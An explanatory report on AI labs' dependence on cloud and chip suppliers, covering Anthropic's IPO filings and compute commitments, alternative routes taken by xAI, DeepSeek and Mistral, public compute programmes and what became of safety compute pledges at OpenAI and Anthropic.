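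Anthropic also relies on its suppliers to reach customers. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of its sales in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to a confidential draft cited in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A business can add Claude to its existing cloud account, and the cloud company collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Reuters calculated that the fees came to about 16 cents of every dollar.

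The 47 per cent figure depends on how Anthropic counts revenue. It records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this practice inflates Anthropic's figures. If Anthropic deducted the fees first, the share would be about 43 per cent. In the first half of 2026, with Microsoft also selling Claude, cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of revenue under Anthropic's accounting method.

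Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest". Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing power, sell its models and offer competing ones. They can also see its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic said they might use this knowledge when deciding how much compute to give it or how hard to promote Claude. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a further warning that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's.

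Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic listed 88. Its warning is therefore not evidence that a partner has held back chips or steered customers away from Claude. But the sales figures show how much damage a cloud company could do if it fell out with Anthropic, because it could reduce both Anthropic's supply of machines and its income.

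### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

The October prospectus set out most of the large contracts one by one. The table follows the summary by Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | What it provides | Commitment | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google-designed TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting from 2026 | Only after a default |
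| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and other cloud capacity | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
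| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |
| AMD | AMD's own chips | More than $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |
| Google and others | Further TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |

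Anthropic has signed non-cancellable commitments to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft that CNA quotes.

Reporters have published very different totals for these commitments, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts during the autumn and left its own total blank until November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* cites $417 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s estimate of about $450 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* cites a range from Fortune.

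| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Compute and infrastructure agreements that Anthropic signed after the end of 2025, lasting from 1 to 20 years | Hindustan Times |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements that Anthropic must pay for over seven to ten years | thezvi |
| $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners, from a September draft | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus the later TPU capacity | UA.News |
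| $782–807 billion | Every deal with an amount in the October prospectus, including ceilings and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total in November for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute | Observer |

The $518 billion figure is the easiest to check. Anthropic's September draft lists $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. Without SpaceX and AMD, the sum is $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the total, which matches the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

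The *Journal*'s $450 billion seems to leave out the Broadcom leases and include two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, at up to $86 billion. Adding that $86 billion to the other September figures, without Broadcom, gives $443 billion.

News reports disagree about when Anthropic signed the $417 billion in agreements. According to UA.News, Fortune reported that Anthropic had signed them all by 31 December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, since Anthropic's non-cancellable computing commitments on that date were only $54.6 billion, and its leases that had not yet begun were about $50 billion. Bloomberg's report, which Hindustan Times follows, dates the agreements to the months after that, which fits the prospectus much better.

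IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating $807 billion as a fixed debt, because the total combines minimum amounts with the most Anthropic might spend. The $900.9 billion is the best single figure, because it comes from Anthropic and covers leases running as late as 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that about half falls due by 2030, and that Anthropic has further arrangements, with no fixed amounts, worth $150–175 billion.

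### Renting from Elon Musk

SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic began renting chips in two of SpaceX's data centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. The price became public because SpaceX was preparing for a stock market listing, and Anthropic confirmed it to WIRED for *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

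Anthropic then rented much more, and by October it had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. The payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected to do in December. That monthly amount is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027, but after that either can again cancel with 90 days' notice.

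The short notice helps Anthropic if growth slows, because this is the one very large bill it could stop paying within months. It is also a risk, because 90 days would be very little time to replace the machines. Anthropic could reduce that risk by using SpaceX's chips mainly to answer customers' requests, which are easier to move between sites than a training run.

SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity to train and run its own models while supplying its customers. That could change if Grok became popular. Musk would then have reason to give Anthropic notice, both to use the chips himself and to deprive a competitor of them. But losing $37 billion a year in rent would be a strong reason not to. Anthropic has to rely on that financial incentive, because the contract itself gives it only three months' notice.

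### Suppliers that lend their customers the money

Some of the money for these contracts comes from the suppliers, an arrangement critics call circular. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets.

The criticism fitted the deals of 2023, when Anthropic's cloud commitments were roughly as large as the investments it received, but it fits less well now. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion, more than three times what Amazon has invested or promised. Its minimum payments to Google are more than two and a half times what Google has invested or promised. Most of the money for these payments will have to come from customers, lenders and other shareholders. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7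 billion.

Broadcom is partly guaranteeing debt used to buy its own equipment. In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the shortfall up to that level. For example, if the debt were $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the lenders up to $29 billion, and they would lose the remaining $11 billion.

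Under a separate agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can pay some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes at 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15 per cent discount. Google and AMD also tie some of their funding to leases or to Anthropic deploying their equipment, which makes it harder for Anthropic to choose chips on merit alone. Anthropic told investors that raising money on the stock market could give it a freer choice.

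OpenAI's finances have similar loops. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes how Nvidia replaced a $100 billion letter of intent with a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments. That figure is sales rather than profit, but it is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested or promised to invest by early 2023.

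### Who controls Anthropic's votes

Anthropic took this money without giving its suppliers control of the company. It did so by creating several classes of shares:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value but no vote. Google and Amazon hold these.
- A single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. It belongs to a company in which each of the seven founders has one vote, so any four of them can decide.
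- A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Selling more shares cannot dilute the Anthropic founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes. This matters because founders normally lose some voting power each time they bring in new investors, and Anthropic will probably need to raise money repeatedly. Class A shareholders together have 49.9 per cent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this arrangement could make an unwanted merger or takeover more difficult.

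Anthropic's founders and the trust can still disagree. The trust chooses most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Employees hold another class of shares with votes on special matters, and thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would give Anthropic's employees a formal way to challenge the trust, at least if the founders agreed with them, whereas OpenAI's employees forced their board to reverse its 2023 dismissal of Altman by threatening to leave.

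Suppliers therefore cannot vote to replace Anthropic's managers, whereas Google could replace DeepMind's. They can still refuse to invest more, which would hurt Anthropic more as its bills grow.

### The Pentagon dispute as a test

In February 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put pressure on Anthropic's independence by naming it a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The label is meant for companies whose products might endanger national security. The government used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

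Anthropic kept its limits and sued in March, arguing that the government was retaliating against it. A federal judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favour, but a court in Washington, DC, sided with the government in a separate, narrower case. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* and Hindustan Times report that the dispute is still under appeal.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear to have stayed close to Anthropic, although their own work for the Pentagon gave them a reason to keep their distance. Google's current commitment to supply Anthropic started in April 2026 and Amazon's in May, both after the designation. Microsoft's contract grew from at least $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in October. The cloud companies also kept selling Claude, and their marketplaces brought in almost half of its revenue in the first six months of the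 year.

The three suppliers had a lot to lose by dropping Anthropic. Amazon and Google owned large stakes in it, and all three could expect tens of billions of dollars in payments. Anthropic did not compromise, and the contracts do not show whether any of the three privately urged it to.

Having several suppliers may have mattered less here than having valuable ones. A single cloud company with a large stake in Anthropic would have had much the same reason to stand by it. All three of Anthropic's cloud providers also work for the Pentagon. If the government had issued a broader order forbidding its contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and the courts had allowed it, Anthropic could have lost its supply from all three at once.

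Anthropic could also afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, mostly because of business customers. A lab with only a few large customers, or one that needed to raise money that month, would have found it harder to refuse.

### Does having several suppliers give a lab more autonomy?

Having several suppliers gives each one less power over an AI lab. The best evidence is OpenAI's dispute with Microsoft over Amazon in the spring of 2026. Amazon was willing to host and sell OpenAI's products, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights instead of going to court. Before 2025 OpenAI had no other supplier to turn to, so it could only complain about Microsoft's terms.

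Anthropic has gone further technically by building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so that it can move jobs between them. It has also started a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases computing equipment itself and other companies provide the building and power. This should reduce its reliance on cloud companies that compete with it.

Anthropic may still be less independent than its number of suppliers suggests. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic will lease through Broadcom. These leases, Google's own contract and the later TPU capacity account for just over half of the $782–807 billion. A fault in a TPU design, or a shortage at the factories that make TPUs, would affect all three arrangements, although Google cannot switch off chips in somebody else's data centre.

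The minimum payments also make it harder for Anthropic to put pressure on suppliers by threatening to leave. It can move its work from Google to Amazon, but it would still have to pay Google, so for years such threats will be useful mainly in negotiations for new capacity. Anthropic accepted this in return for security, since Google and Amazon must also deliver and Broadcom cannot cancel its leases unless Anthropic defaults. Anthropic has more flexibility but less security with SpaceX, because either company can leave quickly.

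OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore replaced much of their dependence on a particular cloud company with dependence on growth and on investors who expect it. A lab has to order its computers years ahead, and Amodei said in a podcast in early 2026 that if revenue grew fivefold in a year rather than tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

Anthropic is not close to that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, and it must pay $70.7 billion on its commitments in the year to September 2027, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. But it would owe the same amount if it held back a model or turned away a customer. Its founders have the votes to do either, and no supplier can forbid it, though they would have to ask investors for more money sooner with each month of lost sales.

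## Labs that took other routes to compute, 2023–2026

A few labs got most of their compute without going through Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Elon Musk's xAI built its own data centres, the Chinese lab DeepSeek used chips that a hedge fund paid for, and Mistral raised money in Europe to build data centres there. If relying on a large cloud provider weakens a lab's safety commitments, one might expect these labs to have kept stronger ones.

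### xAI paid for its own machines

Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. xAI opened the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and then built Colossus II nearby. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. No cloud company could ration those chips or object to xAI's customers, as Microsoft could with OpenAI.

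xAI's computers cost far more than it earned. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its stock market listing, gives combined figures for its AI business, which includes xAI and the social network X. In 2025 the business had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. In the first three months of 2026 it spent another $7.7 billion on capital projects, more than nine times its revenue for the quarter.

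Investors covered the gap at first. BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco and state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the investors that put $20 billion into xAI in January 2026. At that quarter's rate of capital spending, the money would have lasted about eight months, even without operating losses.

SpaceX bought xAI the following month, paying in shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. Musk's stated reason was that AI would outgrow the electricity available on Earth, so SpaceX should launch data centres into orbit. Isidore (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, suggested that the merger could also be a sign of how much cash xAI needed. Both explanations concern the cost of compute,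 but xAI needed the money immediately, and orbital data centres were years away.

SpaceX was a richer owner, but its funds were limited. Its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI business lost. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it had $29.1 billion of debt. It listed its shares in June, which gave it another way to raise money for chips.

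Owning the machines therefore freed xAI from cloud companies but left it dependent on whoever could pay for them. The merger changed less about who was in charge, because Musk controlled both companies. At SpaceX he has the kind of control that OpenAI's other founders refused him in 2017. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that one class of shares carries ten votes per share and elects most of the board. The Decoder reports that Musk holds most of those shares and has 85.1 per cent of the votes.

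DeepMind's founders had to argue with an owner who wanted something different. Musk is both xAI's founder and its owner, so neither outsiders nor its researchers have much power over how he runs it. He can also use its computers for other purposes, and within months of the merger SpaceX was renting Colossus to Anthropic. SpaceX still relies on Nvidia for chips. It has agreed on a general framework with Tesla for a chip-making venture called Terafab, but the companies had not settled on any specific projects when SpaceX filed its prospectus.

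### What xAI did with its freedom

xAI began as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public good, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). It was still a separate company and owned most of its compute, so neither decision can be blamed on a cloud supplier.

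Former xAI employees say the lab cared little about safety. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Half of xAI's founders had left by then. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by engineer Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. Later events made these complaints more believable, though people who leave on bad terms may exaggerate.

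In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that in 11 days Grok produced and posted about three million sexualised images on X, including more than 20,000 that appeared to show children. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* takes these figures from a complaint that Virginia filed against SpaceX in November 2026. xAI limited the tools to paying subscribers in January 2026, but Virginia alleges that those subscribers could still make such images.

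Oregon sued on the same day. The company replied that offenders had worked hard to get around its safeguards and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The courts have not yet ruled. Stronger filters would have taken very little compute compared with training Grok, so a compute shortage is a poor explanation for the failure.

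xAI has since published more about safety. In a framework dated December 2025, xAI (2025) set out how it would manage catastrophic risks, and said this complied with California's new law on frontier AI. xAI (2026) issued a new version in June. The model card that xAI released with Grok 4.6 in August covers tests on cyberattacks, biology and attempts to bypass safeguards. The law probably had something to do with this, since it applies to a large developer whoever owns the computers.

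### DeepSeek had money but could not buy the best chips

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer trades using mathematical models and had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research. In its early years, DeepSeek had no outside investors waiting for a product, and Liang chose to publish its models for anyone to download.

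DeepSeek's main constraint came from the US government, which banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip restrictions were. Nvidia responded to the ban with the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023.

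DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report of December 2024 explains several ways in which it saved compute:

- V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This "mixture of experts" design sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle.
- Most of the multiplication used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take up more memory and are slower to process.
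- The software scheduled data transfers to happen while the chips were calculating, so the H800's slow connections held up the work less.
- V3 stores a compressed record of the text it has already read, which makes inference cheaper.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chip-hour figure is plausible. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and at six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations. At 1.44×10^18 useful operations per chip-hour, training would take 2.3 million chip-hours.

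Many people compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 with American labs' entire budgets, and in January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek had reported that the sum covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which DeepSeek could not simply rent from an American cloud for two months. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is an outsider's guess, but DeepSeek plainly needed to spend far more than $5.6 million before it could train V3.

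DeepSeek has been moving to chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, which the US government cannot stop it from buying. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the switch, but that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with Huawei engineers helping on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, where a chip failure disrupts one reply rather than weeks of work.

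The switch replaces an American supplier with one that the Chinese government supports and that struggles to make enough chips under US sanctions. OpenAI could play Amazon off against Microsoft because both wanted its business. DeepSeek cannot bargain this way with the US government, which refuses to let it have the best chips, and the Chinese government, which has legal authority over it.

### Mistral chose European backers

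Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Microsoft took a small stake, but the Dutch lithography company ASML was the largest backer in Mistral's 2025 funding round, paying €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral. ASML does not rent out compute or sell rival models, so it has fewer ways to pressure Mistral than Google has to pressure Anthropic.

Mistral announced its own cloud service in June 2025, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip has two and a half times the computing power of an H100, the site has the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Mistral also has to repay the loan whether or not it attracts customers.

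Mistral's independence is a selling point for European governments and businesses that are uneasy about American clouds, since they can run its models in Europe or on their own machines. This gives Mistral a reason to avoid relying on a hyperscaler, but no particular reason to delay a model or turn away a buyer. Its customers worry about who controls their data and services, which is a separate issue from whether a future model might be dangerous.

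### New labs that still use Google's computers

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to build only a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and to sell no products until it succeeded. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

Ilya Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence, still needed chips, and in April 2025 Google announced that it would supply the lab with TPUs. Within days, Reuters reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in it. Sutskever kept control of the company and turned down an offer from Meta to buy it that year. Afterwards he wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

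By November 2025 Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion. Sutskever argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that this money went further than it seemed, because larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers. That was true of OpenAI. But Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, about three times what Safe Superintelligence had raised, and that most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training. A lab with no revenue also has to raise more from investors when its money runs out.

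Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, has a similar arrangement with Google. Dean and three colleagues started it in August 2026 to automate research with AI agents that propose experiments, run them and learn from the results. They made it a public benefit corporation. Dean said they "might make decisions that are not in the company's financial interest" if society would gain, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Dean thought this would be easier outside a public company.

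Google will supply Discovery Loop's computing power for at least the startup's first year, GeekWire reports. The two companies will also work together on machine learning software, Pichai told staff. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* lists Alphabet as an investor in the funding round, which closed on 2 December, but two venture capital firms led the round and more than 200 individuals took part. Tradingcenter.it's *Alphabet nel round da 1,2 miliardi di Discovery Loop* notes that the announcement did not give the size of Alphabet's investment or stake.

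If Discovery Loop spent the whole $1.2 billion on H100s at $2 an hour, it could rent about 68,000 of them for a year. That is a lot for 43 people, and about 4 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. At this size the company could still move to another cloud without much trouble. Its position will be weaker if its experiments work and it needs ten times as much computing power, particularly if it has written its software for TPUs. Neither lab has published its contract with Google, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google has a veto, exclusive rights or early access to the research.

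### How much compute governments provide

Governments have also started to pay for AI compute, mostly so that academics and small companies can use it. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers without large-scale compute may be unable to check companies' claims about frontier systems. Researchers would also have trouble staying neutral if they used machines owned by the companies they were checking.

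The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", which offer time on public supercomputers and help with using them. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The combined capacity of these programs, measured in H100-equivalents, is a tiny fraction of OpenAI's.

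| Public resource | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US research resource, pilot | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER in Germany, the largest AI factory machine | 24,000 | 1.4% |

The American figure is a 2024 estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two are counts of Nvidia chips roughly as fast as an H100. The other European machines in service at the end of 2025 were much smaller than JUPITER.

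Isambard-AI could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about three weeks if nobody else were using it. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 350 million chip-hours, would take Isambard-AI more than seven years and JUPITER about 20 months. Hundreds of research groups share these computers, so no group could have one to itself for anywhere near that long.

Britain plans to expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030, to roughly 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 per cent of what OpenAI had in 2025. The European Union wants several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be large enough for big training runs if a single lab could book most of a site. Labs that use public compute still depend on companies and governments. The chips come mostly from Nvidia, the American pilot relies partly on cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft, and a government can change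 its priorities or cut the budget.

A public programme can give outside researchers enough compute to test published models and study safety methods without a lab's permission, but for now it is not an alternative to the hyperscalers for a frontier lab.

### Did labs outside the hyperscalers keep stronger safety commitments?

The best available comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table leaves out two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both received a D-.

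| Lab | Who pays | Who owns most of the machines | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors, including Amazon and Google | Cloud companies | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors, including Microsoft | Cloud companies | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Meta | Meta | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | SpaceX and its shareholders | SpaceX | F (0.65) |
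| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | The lab and the fund | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Customers, European and other investors, lenders | Partly Mistral | F (0.33) |

The three labs most closely tied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft ranked highest, and all three that had avoided such ties failed. The experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral's leaders played down and sometimes dismissed the risks from frontier AI.

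Some of the gap reflects how much the companies disclose. Five of the nine answered the institute's questionnaire, and those five ranked highest. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, so they may have had safety practices the experts didn't know about. But xAI also got an F for current harms, and the images on X were public.

Each of the three failing grades also has an explanation that has little to do with compute. Musk has strong views about restricting what Grok can produce. DeepSeek answers to Chinese regulators, and the institute thinks DeepSeek's grade largely reflects their rules. Mistral's leaders are sceptical of the dangers the experts asked about. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AI before they had any suppliers, which may explain their labs' higher grades better than anything the suppliers did.

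Following one lab over time does not solve the problem. xAI merged with SpaceX between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and its grade fell from a D to an F. But the image scandal broke in the same months, and the institute added new measures of safety incidents and military use, so the lower grade doesn't show what effect the merger had.

There are too few labs, and they differ too much in their founders, countries, budgets and customers, to isolate the effect of compute. But the comparison does show that independence from hyperscalers is not enough to make a lab careful, since xAI had that independence and released Grok 4 without a safety report. A lab that began with strong safety commitments and owned its computers would be a better test. Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop come closest to meeting the first condition, but both rely on Google for compute.

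## What happened to safety commitments that cost compute or time, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made safety commitments that required compute or time. Such commitments are expensive, whereas publishing safety principles costs a lab almost nothing. Chips given to safety researchers can't also serve customers or train the next model, and a lab that delays a model still has to pay for its data centres.

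### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to get AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend, a problem called alignment. Labs relied heavily on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once the answers were too advanced for people to judge. It planned to build an AI system that could research alignment about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute".

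OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the compute commitment twice, in different words. At the top of the post, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would use the 20 per cent over four years on the problem of superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

Both versions of the promise referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow as OpenAI bought more. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity, measured in electric power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. A fifth of its 2023 capacity would have been about 2 per cent of its capacity two years later. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise while giving safety research a smaller share of its compute each year.

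According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, about six people familiar with the team said it never got close to 20 per cent. One said nobody had explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the compute in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when the team disbanded.

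In practice the Superalignment team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary research budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. A source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

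Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. Both accounts may be right, because OpenAI was already short of compute for ChatGPT when it made the promise.

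Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Brockman replied that the company would focus more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. Such tests are useful, but they are closer to the next product than the work Superalignment had set out to do.

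OpenAI later said that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the whole company, and that it was still honouring the commitment. The sentence about many teams supports this reading, but the line at the top of the announcement comes straight after the introduction of the team and its leaders, which supports the team's reading that the compute was meant for them. Without an account of how much compute OpenAI's safety work used, outsiders cannot check whether the company kept even the broader promise.

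Nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud supplier, asked OpenAI to cut safety research. OpenAI's own managers refused the requests. The shortage forced them to choose among several uses for their chips, but they could have divided the chips differently.

### How much compute Anthropic gives to safety research

Anthropic published figures for its own safety compute in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13–20 July, about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety. In research led by its model, Claude, the share was about 12 per cent.

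According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing models for dangerous behaviour. Some research helps with both safety and capability. For example, a better way of checking a model's reasoning might make the model easier to supervise and better at mathematics. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted work that served both equally as capability research, and therefore called its figures conservative.

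The 6 and 12 per cent figures are shares of different totals, not the two ends of a range. The 12 per cent covers only research that Claude led, though people were still involved in all of it. If, for illustration, that research had used a quarter of all research compute, safety would have received 4 per cent of the rest. One likely reason for the difference is that people still lead the large training runs, which use huge amounts of compute and count as capability work.

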